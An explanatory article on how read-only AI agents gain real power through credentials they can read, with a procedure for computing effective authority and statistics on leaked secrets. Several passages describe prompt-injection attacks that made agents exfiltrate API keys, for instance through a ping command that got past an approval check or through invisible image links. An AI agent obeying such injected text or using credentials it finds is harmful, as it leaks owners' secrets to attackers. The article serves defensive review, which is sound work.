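# How read access to secrets and credentials gives an AI agent the power to act

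## Agents, credentials and what read-only means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file reader, a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then outputs either another request or a final answer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 128 papers, sorts these tools into two groups. Retrieval tools collect information, for instance by searching or by reading a file. Execution tools change something, for instance by writing files, sending emails or running commands.

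A read-only agent has only retrieval tools, which let it observe but not change anything. Kim and colleagues place it between a chatbot that only replies in text and an agent that edits files or runs commands, and they expect the security risk to grow as agents can do more. Someone deciding how much access to give an agent will therefore tend to see read access as the cautious choice.

Files, inboxes and browser storage contain credentials. A credential is anything that a person or program presents to a system to prove the right to use it, such as a password or a key. Most credentials are also secrets, meaning they protect an account only while others don't know them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design proposal for safer agent logins, lists the credentials that a coding agent typically inherits from the developer whose computer it runs on: a key for logging in to remote machines,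 a token for the code-hosting site GitHub, a saved cloud login, and a token for publishing software packages. An agent that reads one of these may gain a permission that nobody decided to give it.

### How a program proves that it may act

Suppose a company keeps its invoices with an online billing service, and a script needs to fetch one. Beforehand, an employee logged in to the service and asked for an API key, a long random string that the service ties to the company's account. (An API is the interface through which programs, as opposed to people, use a service.) The script then sends a request like this:

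```
GET /invoices/1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: billing.example
Authorization: Bearer k7Qz93hTmW
```

The first line gives the action and its object, the second names the server, and the third contains the key. The service looks up the key, finds the account, checks that the key permits reading invoices, and returns the invoice. The key is the only proof of identity in the request. A service could also check the network address the request came from, but nothing in this exchange requires it to.

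Changing GET to DELETE in the same request, with the same key, deletes the invoice only if the key's scope allows it. The scope is the set of actions and resources that the credential permits. The employee may have wanted the key only for reading, but if the service issued it with full rights, the DELETE request succeeds too.

The third line follows a standard for OAuth, a widely used system that lets a person authorise a program to act at a service without giving the program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as a token that any possessor can use in every way that any other possessor can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. More generally, a bearer credential is any credential that works for whoever holds a copy, such as the billing key above. A key-bound token works only if the sender also proves that it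 holds a separate private key, so a copy of the token alone is useless. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) points out that this protection fails if an attacker obtains both the token and the key.

Jones and Hardt also specify how a service should refuse a request. If a token has expired or been revoked by its owner, the service returns the error "invalid_token". If the token is valid but doesn't permit the action, the service returns "insufficient_scope" and may include the required scope in its response. One request is therefore often enough to find out whether a service still accepts a stray token, and a few more will show part of what the token permits. Someone reviewing an agent's access can test a token the same way or ask whoever issued it. Scope names are a less reliable guide to what a token permits, because each service defines its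 own and there is no central registry.

### The kinds of credential an agent may meet

OAuth uses two kinds of token. The program sends an access token with each request to the service, and it sends a refresh token only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token. A session cookie is a string that a website stores in the browser after login, so the user stays logged in from page to page. A private key is the secret half of a key pair. Its holder signs a message with it, and the service checks the signature with the public half, so the holder never has to send the private key. A one-time code is a short number that an app generates or a service sends, usually as a second step after a password. A cloud machine identity is a credential that a cloud platform supplies to a program running on it, so the owner doesn't have to store a permanent key there.

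Several of the time limits below come from *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* and a draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), both guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. They address federal systems, and a commercial service may choose different limits.

| Credential | How long it usually lasts | Does a copy suffice? | Can it create further credentials? |
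|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Until someone changes it | Yes, unless the service wants a second proof | Yes: a login yields a session, and account settings often offer new keys |
| API key | Until someone revokes it, unless it has an expiry date | Yes, as a rule | Only if its scope covers managing keys or users |
| OAuth access token | One hour or less, under the standard advice | Yes, unless key-bound | Seldom; depends on scope |
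| OAuth refresh token | Long; OAuth 2.0 sets no limit | Often, with exceptions described below | Yes, new access tokens |
| Session cookie | Until logout or a time limit | Usually | Often, through the account's settings |
| Private key | Months or years | Yes, unless a passphrase or hardware protects it | Yes, if services trust it to sign tokens |
| One-time code | Ten minutes at most, for one use | Once, usually together with a password | Yes: it completes a login |
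| Cloud machine identity | Short, with automatic renewal | Usually, until it expires | Depends on the rights of the machine |

NIST tells services not to make people change their passwords periodically, and to force a change only when there is evidence of compromise. A password in a five-year-old document may therefore still open the account.

An expired access token is harmless by itself, but a refresh token saved with it can be used to get a new one. The sample server response in Jones and Hardt contains both a refresh token and an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds, so a program that saves the whole response to disk saves both. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent everything the user granted to the program, and a thief who can replay one can use it to get access tokens. Parecki (2026), in a proposed addition to OAuth, describes refresh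 tokens with a broader scope than the access tokens issued with them. According to a later draft from the IETF, the body behind the OAuth standards, OAuth 2.0 has no rule on how long refresh tokens last and describes them only as "typically long-lasting".

A copied refresh token does not always work, however. OAuth lets only the program that received a refresh token use it, and some programs, such as an application on a company's own server, can keep a credential of their own secret. The thief needs that credential too, which an agent with access to the same configuration folder may well find. For programs that cannot keep a credential secret, such as phone apps, the server must either bind the refresh token to a key or replace it at every use and reject the old one. Even with replacement, a copy works if the thief uses it before the rightful program uses the original.

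Logging out is not a reliable way to disable stray tokens because, according to NIST's *Session Management*, access and refresh tokens may stay valid long after the user has ended the session and left the application. The same guidance treats session cookies as short-term secrets and advises that cookies that work as bearer tokens should not persist after the browser restarts. Many websites offer to keep users logged in for longer, so a reviewer should check how long the specific site's sessions last.

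Whether an agent can copy a private key depends on where the key is stored. NIST distinguishes exportable keys, which can be stored where ordinary software can reach them, from non-exportable keys, which stay inside protected hardware. An agent that can read files can copy an exportable key if the file permissions allow it. The worst case is a key that a login system uses to sign its tokens, because Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that anyone who copies it can produce tokens that other systems will accept as genuine. Their draft recommends replacing such keys after 30 days to one year, depending on the type of system, so a key copied on its first day would stay useful for at least several weeks unless someone noticed.

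One-time codes have the tightest limits. Under the NIST rules, a service accepts each code only once, and the clock value used to generate an app's codes must change at least every two minutes. A login that uses a code sent to the user must finish within ten minutes, which is plenty of time for software. An app computes its codes from a stored key that stays the same while the app remains registered, so anyone who copies the key can compute every later code.

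Short-lived credentials are also less common in agent software. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. It found that 88 per cent of the servers needed credentials, 53 per cent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5 per cent used OAuth. The figures are second-hand and cover only open-source servers, but they suggest that an agent's own configuration is a likely place to find a long-lived bearer credential.

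### What happens when an agent reads a file

A developer asks an agent why an application will not start. The model outputs a call to its file-reading tool with the name of the application's settings file, which contains a database address, a port number and a password. The tool is an ordinary program that opens the file with the permissions of the user account it runs under. It returns the text, including the password, unless someone has built in a filter.

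The surrounding program then adds this text to the context, which is everything the model receives as input: the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. It sends the context to the machine that runs the model. With most commercial models, this machine belongs to the provider, so the password has left the developer's computer. The model typically needs the earlier material again at each later step, so the program sends the password again, possibly dozens of times in a long task.

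The surrounding program may also save a transcript of the session, which can include the full results of tool calls. Some transcripts stay on the developer's disk and others go to a company server. Providers may store the material too, under terms that differ between services. Agents with a longer memory can also keep it there, since Kim and colleagues describe memory as holding past actions and sometimes persisting between sessions.

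The developer may not notice any of this, because the agent's final answer might mention only a misspelt database address while the password remains in the context and the transcript. Deleting the settings file afterwards removes only one of several copies, and the next agent can read the transcript if it is saved on disk.

### A tool that cannot write and an agent that cannot cause writing

It is fairly easy to check that a file-reading tool cannot write, by inspecting its code or testing it. Checking whether the agent can cause a write requires looking beyond that tool, because the change may happen through another tool, happen on another computer, or be made by another person.

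An agent may have a file reader and a tool that opens web pages, both of which count as retrieval. Jones and Hardt describe a way to send a token inside a web address. They advise against it, but a service may still support it. With such a service, the agent can read a credential from a file and present it by opening an address. This gives the agent at least private data outside its grant. The agent can also change data if the service is carelessly designed so that opening an address triggers an action.

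In other cases the agent only passes the secret on. Prompt injection is text in a web page, document or other material that an agent reads and treats as an instruction. An attacker might hide a line in a web page that tells the agent to look for keys and append them to the next address it opens. If the agent complies, the attacker's server receives the key, and the attacker uses it from a computer with no restrictions. Ganesan points out that bearer secrets work from any machine, for anything they permit. The agent has not written any files, and a log of its tool calls would show only reads. An agent can also pass on a secret without an attacker's involvement, when it quotes a configuration file that contains the secret in a report and the report goes to a second agent that has a command line.

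The same risks exist without AI. Lodderstedt and colleagues consider an intruder who can only read a web server's logs, and they recommend key-bound tokens partly because the intruder could replay ordinary tokens found there. An AI agent adds to these risks because it can read a great deal quickly and a stranger's text might steer it.

Read access does not always give an agent the power to act. An agent confined to a folder of published press releases will probably find no credentials. An expired access token is useless to it without a refresh token, and a live key adds little if its scope covers only documents the agent may already read. Judging a read-only agent therefore means asking what the agent, or anyone who steers it or receives its output, could change with the credentials it can read.

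## Working out what power a readable credential adds

A bearer credential works for anyone who has a copy, and an agent that reads one has a copy. Reading the credential therefore gives the agent its permissions, including any permission to make changes, even if the owner gave the agent only read access.

Operating-system researchers have described this situation in terms of capabilities. A capability is a ticket that names a resource and lists what the holder may do with it. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, calls a capability "permissions encoded as information". A process that receives a copy gets the same access, because the system doesn't look the holder up in a list or require another key. For this reason, Bishop adds, systems normally keep capabilities out of reach of ordinary processes.

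An API key in a settings file works in much the same way, but any program that can open the file can copy the key. Unlike a capability, the key doesn't include the address of its resource, so someone who finds it may have to work out which service accepts it. The lines around the key usually show which one.

### Four conditions

The argument doesn't hold for every string that looks like a key. A credential adds a power to change something only if all of these conditions are met:

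- The secret is live, so the service still accepts it.
- A copy suffices, with no further proof of identity.
- The scope includes writing, which here covers any change, such as deleting a file, spending money, sending a message or creating a new user.
- The agent, or someone who sees its output, can present the credential to the service.

Many exposed secrets do not work. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub pages that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9 per cent) were valid. Because those files were public, owners and services had a strong reason to revoke the secrets. The share of valid secrets in a company's private files could be much higher.

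An agent that copies a key-bound token also needs the key to use it, and an agent that copies a password may also need a second factor. Restricting a credential to certain network addresses stops outsiders from using it, but may not stop an agent that runs on the company's own server, because the agent then has an accepted address.

Reviewers may overlook the people who see an agent's output. An agent that can only read files can't send anything to a cloud service, but a colleague who sees a credential in its answer or transcript could use it to log in to that service.

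If a reviewer can't find out whether a condition is met, the safe course is to assume that it is. The assessment also needs a date, because someone may later widen a key's scope or give the agent another tool.

### The procedure for effective authority

These conditions settle what one credential adds. They don't settle what an agent can reach, because a credential that permits only reading may open a place where a more powerful one lies. Effective authority is everything the agent could do with its granted permissions and every credential it can reach through them. A reviewer can work it out as follows:

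1. List the agent's granted permissions. Include everything that the tool's user account can open, even if the task needs only one folder.
2. List every credential that the agent could read with those permissions.
3. Set aside the credentials that are dead, that need a further proof nobody can supply, or that nobody can present. Keep the ones that permit only reading.
4. Add the permissions of the remaining credentials to the list of permissions.
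5. Return to step 2 with the longer list, and stop when a round adds nothing.
6. Search the final list for anything that changes data, spends money or alters who has access.

In symbols, let A₀ be the set of granted permissions. Let C(A) be the set of usable credentials that someone with permissions A could read, and let P(C) be everything those credentials permit. Each round then computes:

```
Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ P(C(Aₙ))
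```

The result is the first set that the next round leaves unchanged. The procedure only adds permissions, so the reviewer can take the credentials in any order and get the same result. If there are N credentials to find, the procedure ends after at most N + 1 rounds, because every round except the last must add at least one new credential. If some credentials can create others, the reviewer can keep the process finite by counting whatever the new credentials could permit among the permissions of the one that creates them.

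Each round should also include rechecking the credentials set aside earlier. A password that needs an emailed code becomes usable once another credential gives access to the mailbox, and a key-bound token becomes usable if its private key turns up in a backup.

### A worked case

Suppose a company runs an online shop and gives an agent read access to the shop's code repository so that staff can ask it how the software works. The agent's only tool is a file reader. Its answers appear in a chat channel that includes outside contractors, who cannot access the repository themselves.

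A configuration file in the repository contains the cloud key that a nightly backup script uses. The script used the key last night, so the key is live. The cloud provider accepts it from anywhere, and a contractor can get it just by asking the agent what the file contains.

The cloud key gives read access to the encrypted backups and to the company's vault, a service that stores secrets and provides them to authorised programs. An engineer gave the key access to the vault so that the script could fetch the backup password, but didn't limit the access to that entry. The key therefore also gives access to a deployment token, which permits installing new versions of the shop's software.

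| Round | New permissions | Credentials that become readable |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read the repository | Cloud key |
| 1 | Read the encrypted backups and every entry in the vault | Backup password, deployment token, password of a test database that no longer exists |
| 2 | Decrypt the backups; install new versions of the shop's software | Password of the customer database, which the servers pass to the software |
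| 3 | Read, change and delete customers' orders | None |

The reviewer sets aside the test database's password because it no longer works, then searches the decrypted backups and finds no further credentials there. The next round adds nothing, so the procedure ends. A contractor using an agent that can only read files could therefore delete every order the shop has taken.

A reviewer who judged the cloud key alone would have found that it permits no changes and might have dismissed it. A reviewer who looked only for write permissions would also have missed the customer database, because the deployment token doesn't list it, but whoever installs the software can include a few lines that use the password the servers supply.

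The table also helps the company decide what to fix. If the company limits the cloud key to the one vault entry that the script needs, the key no longer gives access to the deployment token or to anything that depends on it. The contractor could still read the customers' data in the backups, which may be serious enough, but could no longer change anything. Removing the cloud key from everything the agent can read would prevent both the reading and the changes.

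### The take rule

Following permissions from one holder to the next has a formal precedent. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, started from stories of supposedly secure systems that intruders had compromised within hours. They argued that protection rules look simple but can interact in very complex ways, so informal arguments leave out details that an adversary can exploit. Bishop credits them with the take-grant protection model, which represents a system as a graph so that questions about how permissions pass between holders have provable answers.

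The points of the graph are subjects, such as users, which can act, and objects, such as files, which cannot. An arrow from x to y carries labels for the rights that x has over y: read, write, take or grant. The take rule has this form:

```
If x is a subject with the take right over y,
and y has a right α over z,
then x may acquire the right α over z.
```

Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, give an example with two users. Abel has the take right over Baker, and Baker may read a certain file. Abel can take the right to read the file, and must then use that right to see its contents.

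In the shop, the configuration file has a read right over the vault, and the vault has a right to install software on the servers. An agent with the take right over both the configuration file and the vault could use the rule to acquire the right to install software. More generally, a subject can acquire a right whenever a path of take arrows leads from the subject to something that has that right. The effective-authority procedure follows these paths.

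In the model, however, take and read are separate rights, so a user may be able to read something without being able to take rights from it. Bishop explains that ordinary programs can't create capabilities or pass them around like the contents of a file. But a password in a settings file is part of the file's contents. When reviewers draw such a graph for an agent, they should therefore treat every read arrow to a plain file as also being a take arrow for any bearer credential in that file.

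Bishop and Snyder also distinguish acquiring authority from acquiring information. In their example, Charlie copies a private file into a shared mailbox and Baker reads the copy, without ever gaining the right to read the original. They note that the copy is less useful than the right because it may be incomplete or inaccurate, and because it doesn't change when the original does. Neither limitation matters much for a password. A password is short enough to copy perfectly, and the copy goes out of date only when the owner changes the password, which is why rotation works. In their model, transferring information never adds authority, but it can when the information is a bearer credential.

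Someone can also acquire a right that none of its original owners granted, which Snyder (1980) defines as theft in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. The engineer who left the cloud key in the repository granted the agent no rights over the vault, but the contractor could still get them.

Jones and colleagues' title refers to a practical advantage of the model, which is how quickly a computer can decide whether a given user could ever acquire a given right. The computing time is proportional to the size of the graph, whereas for protection systems in general, no algorithm can decide such questions. Even a company with thousands of credentials could therefore run the calculation quickly. Drawing the graph is much harder, because someone has to find each credential and establish what it permits.

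### The confused deputy

An attacker doesn't always need to see a credential to benefit from it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the computer could run, recorded statistics in a file in its own directory. To allow this, the company gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also contained the company's billing records.

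Users could tell the compiler where to save optional debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. The user had no right to touch that file and learned no password, but could overwrite it just by knowing its name.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler drawing authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it. It could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have each user supply a capability for the output file. The compiler would then write the output using the user's capability, so a user could not make it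 overwrite the billing file just by giving that file's name.

An agent that has read a key is in a similar position. Its user's instructions and a stranger's text arrive in the same context, and the agent can use the key in response to either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, points out that language models process trusted and untrusted material together, without separating it by source. Removing secrets from an agent's answers is therefore not enough if the agent can use a key itself, because an attacker can ask for the action instead of the key.

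### Read-only access that stays read-only

Hardy went on to work on KeyKOS, an operating system in which programs reach everything through capabilities. Such a system has to solve a problem much like the one in the shop. A program may have read-only access to a container that holds other capabilities, some of which permit writing. If the program can fetch and use one of those, its read-only access lets it write.

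KeyKOS deals with this through a special kind of read-only capability called a sense key. EROS, a later research system based on the same principles, has a similar restriction called weak access. When a program fetches a capability through either one, the system returns a weakened version that permits only reading. That version has the same restriction, so anything the program fetches through it is weakened too, however long the chain of fetches. If a capability has no read-only form, the system has to withhold it or return something powerless.

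If the shop's credentials worked like this, the agent could use the cloud credential to open the vault and fetch the deployment credential, but the version it received could not install anything. Many people who grant an agent read-only access probably expect a limit like this.

The weakening works because the operating system stores capabilities apart from ordinary data and carries out every fetch itself, so programs never handle the underlying bits. Unix file descriptors, the numbers by which a program refers to its open files, are similar. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a process gets a file descriptor only by inheriting it or receiving it from another process. Guessing the number or reading it in someone else's notes doesn't give a process access to the file.

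An ordinary file system can't reduce an API key's rights when an agent reads it. It returns the file's characters without marking any of them as a credential. Even if a tool recognised the key, editing it would produce a string that the service rejects, not a key with fewer rights, because the service stores the key's rights in its own records. Some tokens do contain their permissions in readable form, but they also have a signature that any edit would invalidate. Usually only the issuer can produce a weaker credential. A few token formats let any holder derive a more limited token, but a program would still have to find the original and replace it before the agent read the file.

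### Objections

An agent without network access cannot present a key, so it does not meet the condition about presenting. Another person may still be able to present the key, as in the shop, where the agent had only a file reader and the contractor used it. A company that relies on the agent's lack of network access must also control who receives the agent's output.

The company must also be sure that nothing gets out by another route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places. Claude Code mistakenly exempted ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds. The attacker used a prompt hidden in a code file to make the agent read API keys from a settings file and then ping a computer name containing them. Ping first looks up the name,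 and that lookup delivered the keys to the attacker.

That agent had a command line, so it was not read-only. An attack on ChatGPT's Mac application needed no command. Injected instructions caused the application to display an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker. An agent that only writes text can leak a key the same way if the program displaying its text loads images automatically. The paper recommends that a component outside the model check every request before it takes effect, with no way around it. If a company has such a check and also controls the output, the objection is correct.

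Some keys permit only reading. Such a key adds no direct power to change anything, so narrow scopes are worth having. But it may still expose private data that the agent's owner never meant to share, and it may lead to another credential, as the cloud key did. A reviewer therefore needs to check what a read-only key can read before ruling it out as a route to changes.

The most far-reaching objection is that an agent may not use the authority available to it. It may ignore a key or warn its user about it, and experiments on whether agents use the credentials they find show how often this happens better than any graph can. Bishop's model does not account for this, because Bishop assumes that any information that could move has moved. Bishop and Snyder acknowledge assuming perfect cooperation throughout, which they consider prudent but perhaps not very realistic. They suggest counting how many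 parties would have to cooperate, because a larger group is harder to enlist, and Snyder later showed how to find the smallest number exactly.

In the shop, that number is two, because the agent quotes the key and the contractor uses it. If the agent could contact the cloud service itself, the number would be one. Both numbers are small, and an outsider could enlist the agent through prompt injection.

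Effective authority is therefore an upper limit on what could happen with the credentials a reviewer has found, not a prediction of what will happen. It is most useful when it is low, because if the final list contains nothing harmful, nobody has to predict how the agent will behave. If the list includes deleting customers' orders, evidence that the agent behaves well suggests that harm is less likely, but it doesn't cover other people who may get hold of the key. The limit can also be too low, because the reviewer may have missed a credential.

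## How often repositories, tickets and agent files contain secrets

Before anyone searches the material, a reviewer can estimate the chance that a read grant includes a secret from the number of items the agent may read and the share of similar items found to contain one. Most published figures for that share come from companies that sell tools for finding secrets, so a reviewer should know how those companies produced them.

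### What scans of repositories have found

The largest set of figures is in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells software that detects secrets, and it scans public commits (saved batches of changes to a repository) on GitHub. In the commits from 2025, it found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets (secrets written directly into a file), or about 15 per 1,000 commits. The total was 34 per cent higher than a year earlier.

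GitGuardian recognises the keys of known services by their format, such as a fixed prefix. For passwords and other strings without a fixed format, it uses machine learning to judge from context whether they are secrets, then filters out likely false alarms. It also excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates. The company estimates the filter's precision at about 99 per cent or more, based on internal tests.

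The share of repositories with at least one secret is more useful than the total when deciding whether to grant read access. GitGuardian reports that share as 5.6 per cent for public repositories and 32.2 per cent for internal ones, which only a company's own staff can open. It attributes the gap to developers being less careful where they expect no outsiders, and to their leaving in secrets they mean to remove later.

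The internal figure is less reliable than the public one. GitGuardian describes how it scans public GitHub but not how it chose the internal repositories. They probably belong to its customers, who may have more code than most companies, or more trouble with secrets. High figures also help GitGuardian sell its scanning. The contents page of the previous edition, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), put private repositories at 8 times the public rate, compared with about 6 times now. GitGuardian upgraded its filter for false alarms between the two editions, so the ratio may have fallen without any change in developers' behaviour.

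Another GitGuardian sample suggests a lower rate. The company searched the internet for servers running the code-hosting software GitLab that their owners had left open by mistake, and found secrets in 12 per cent of the repositories it scanned there. The owners were not necessarily GitGuardian customers, but some may be hobbyists or small groups whose code differs from a large company's.

### From one repository to several

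Let p be the chance that one repository contains at least one secret. If repositories are independent of each other, the chance that all n of them are free of secrets is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one contains a secret is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

At the internal rate, the chance that at least one of five repositories contains a secret is 1 − 0.678⁵, or about 86 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for ten repositories and for the lower rates.

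| Rate used for one repository | Five repositories | Ten repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub, 5.6% | 25% | 44% |
| GitLab servers left open by mistake, 12% | 47% | 72% |
| Internal repositories, 32.2% | 86% | 98% |

Repositories in one company are unlikely to be independent, because the same people write them, follow the same rules and copy each other's configuration files. If half of all companies had secrets in 60 per cent of their repositories and the other half in 4.4 per cent, the average would still be 32.2 per cent. But the chance that at least one of five repositories at a randomly chosen company contains a secret would fall from 86 to about 60 per cent, and for ten repositories from 98 to about 68 per cent. If each company had secrets in either all of its repositories or none, the chance would stay at 32.2 per cent however many the agent could read.

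Companies vary widely around these averages. In the same example, an agent with five repositories has a 99 per cent chance of encountering a secret at a careless company and a 20 per cent chance at a careful one. A reviewer who has scanned even a few dozen of the company's own repositories should use the rate from that scan instead of GitGuardian's. The expected number of repositories with secrets doesn't depend on whether the repositories are independent. For five internal repositories at the published rate, it is 5 × 0.322, or about 1.6.

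Companies tend to connect an agent to the repositories that staff work on most. These often include deployment scripts and database settings, so they may be more likely to contain secrets than the company's average repository. A tool that shows old versions of files further increases the agent's chance of finding a secret, because a secret deleted from the current version remains in the repository's history.

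*GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (ITPro, 2025) reports that the security company Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies and found that 65 per cent had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. This is a share of companies, and the search included employees' own repositories and deleted forks (separate copies of a repository), so the figure is not comparable with a rate per repository. But it fits the pattern that a large enough collection of code usually contains a secret somewhere, even at companies with skilled developers.

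### Allowing for secrets that no longer work

A detected secret may not work. GitGuardian found 57,000 secrets on the open GitLab servers, of which 12 per cent worked, and 23,000 in Docker images (ready-to-run software packages), of which 15 per cent worked.

The true shares of working secrets are probably higher, because a scanner can test a secret only if it can identify the service the secret belongs to. Of the GitLab secrets, 37,000 were generic, such as plain passwords, and the company says it can't check these automatically. If it could test only the other 20,000, about a third of the testable secrets worked.

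An estimate for live secrets also depends on how many secrets each affected repository contains. If 32.2 per cent of repositories contain secrets, each secret has a 12 per cent chance of working, and these chances are all independent, then the probability that at least one of five repositories contains a live secret is about 18 per cent with one secret per affected repository and about 56 per cent with five. The calculation combines rates from two different samples, so it gives only a rough range. It also leaves out the generic secrets that nobody could test.

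### Chat, tickets and documents

An agent that never sees code can still come across secrets. Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded, 28 per cent were entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack for chat, Jira for tickets and Confluence for documents. A company that scans only its code will miss such incidents. Only 4 per cent appeared both in code and in these tools.

GitGuardian points out that people often paste credentials into these tools during an outage, when a colleague needs access at once. The pasted secrets tend to be powerful. The company rated 56.7 per cent of the incidents outside code as critical, against 43.7 per cent of those only in code. These ratings come from its own risk score, so they are weaker evidence than a count. GitGuardian also suggests that some companies store secrets in a vault to keep them out of their code, but staff then copy them into chat.

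The 28 per cent is a share of incidents, not of tickets, so it can't go into the formula above. The rate per ticket is surely much lower than the rate per repository, but an agent usually has access to far more tickets than repositories. If one ticket in 10,000 contained a password, an archive of 50,000 would contain about five, and the chance of at least one would be over 99 per cent. Most ticket systems have a search box, so the agent could find many of these tickets by searching for "password" instead of reading all 50,000.

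Checking a sample doesn't help much with an archive of 50,000 tickets. If a reviewer checks 3,000 random tickets and finds no secrets, the rate is probably below one in 1,000 (with 95 per cent confidence), but up to 50 tickets in the archive could still contain secrets. To show that the archive contains none, the reviewer has to scan all of it.

### Configuration files for MCP servers

GitGuardian also carried out the survey Ganesan cites, which found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them live. GitGuardian blames this partly on the official setup guides, which often have users put an API key directly in the configuration file. Some guides for connecting an agent to a PostgreSQL database show the whole connection string there, including the user name and password.

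GitGuardian reported that Google API keys were the most common type of live secret, at 19.2 per cent, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14 per cent. Keys for the search services Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave made up another third. A stolen search key mainly lets someone run up the owner's bill, whereas a database connection string may let them change or delete records.

GitGuardian reports how many secrets it found but not how many files it searched, so a reviewer can't use these numbers to calculate the chance that a particular MCP file contains a secret. The reviewer can still use them to decide where to look. If the agent's file reader can access the folder containing the agent's own MCP configuration, the reviewer should open that configuration file before estimating anything.

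### Commands that Claude Code saves

When Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval to run a command, one of the possible answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". As Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains, the program then saves the exact command as a permanent rule in a file called settings.local.json, in a hidden folder inside the project. If the command contained a password, the file now does too:

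```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=rainy-harbour psql -h db.example -U owner)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The npm rule is a general pattern and harmless to read. The rule below it contains a database's address, user name and password. A read-only agent that opens the project folder can therefore obtain a credential that a more powerful agent used months earlier.

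Many of these files have become public. The security company Apiiro searched GitHub in early November 2026 and found 104,185 copies, 1,122 of which contained at least one secret, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Those files held 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro's more widely quoted total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also covers older versions of the file, settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, but one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

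About 1.1 per cent of the current files contain a secret, so an agent that read 100 independent files of this kind would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. The rate was higher in a smaller sample. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera searched about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and found the settings file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 contained credentials, or about one in 13.

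Neither rate covers the files that stay on developers' own computers, which a local agent would read. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026) is one developer's account of finding 37 credentials in an unpublished settings file, all from approved commands. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it illustrates how many secrets a single file may collect if nobody checks it.

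Claude Code tries to keep the file private by adding it to the list of files ignored by Git, the program that tracks changes to code. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* points out that this list is stored on one developer's laptop and isn't copied with the project. A developer who copies the project to another computer loses the protection.

GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences of secrets and found every one in a rule with the exact form that Claude Code's permission prompt produces, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Claude co-authored the commit that changed the exposed file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. Both findings count against the explanation given by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code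 at Anthropic. He argued that people must have created the files by hand and committed them, because the program would otherwise have excluded them. Cherny also said that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem.

GitGuardian's count is much larger than Apiiro's because it includes everything that developers published between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, even if they later deleted it. Infobae reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 repositories, and that 5,343 of those credentials, or about 17 per cent, worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian said that it didn't know what had changed. The monthly figures count new leaks to public GitHub, so the fall doesn't mean that old settings files on developers' computers are safe to read.

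Cybernews reports that Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files, in notes that one agent session wrote for the next, and in the auto-approve settings of Microsoft's Copilot.

### Skills

A skill is an add-on for an agent, usually a folder with written instructions and some scripts. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a public marketplace. They searched these for credential-related words and patterns and kept 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container with fake credentials, three times with an ordinary request and three times with hostile text in the material the skill processed. Researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills with suspicious results and confirmed that 520, or 3.1 per cent of the sample, leaked credentials. They judged 83 of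 these to be deliberately malicious.

Only 107 of the 520 skills, or about 0.6 per cent of all the skills sampled, had a credential written into their files where an agent could simply read it. A far more common fault, found in 352 skills, was a script that printed the user's own credentials while it ran, often because the developer had forgotten to remove a line added for testing. The printed credentials then enter the context and perhaps a saved transcript, which a read-only agent may later open.

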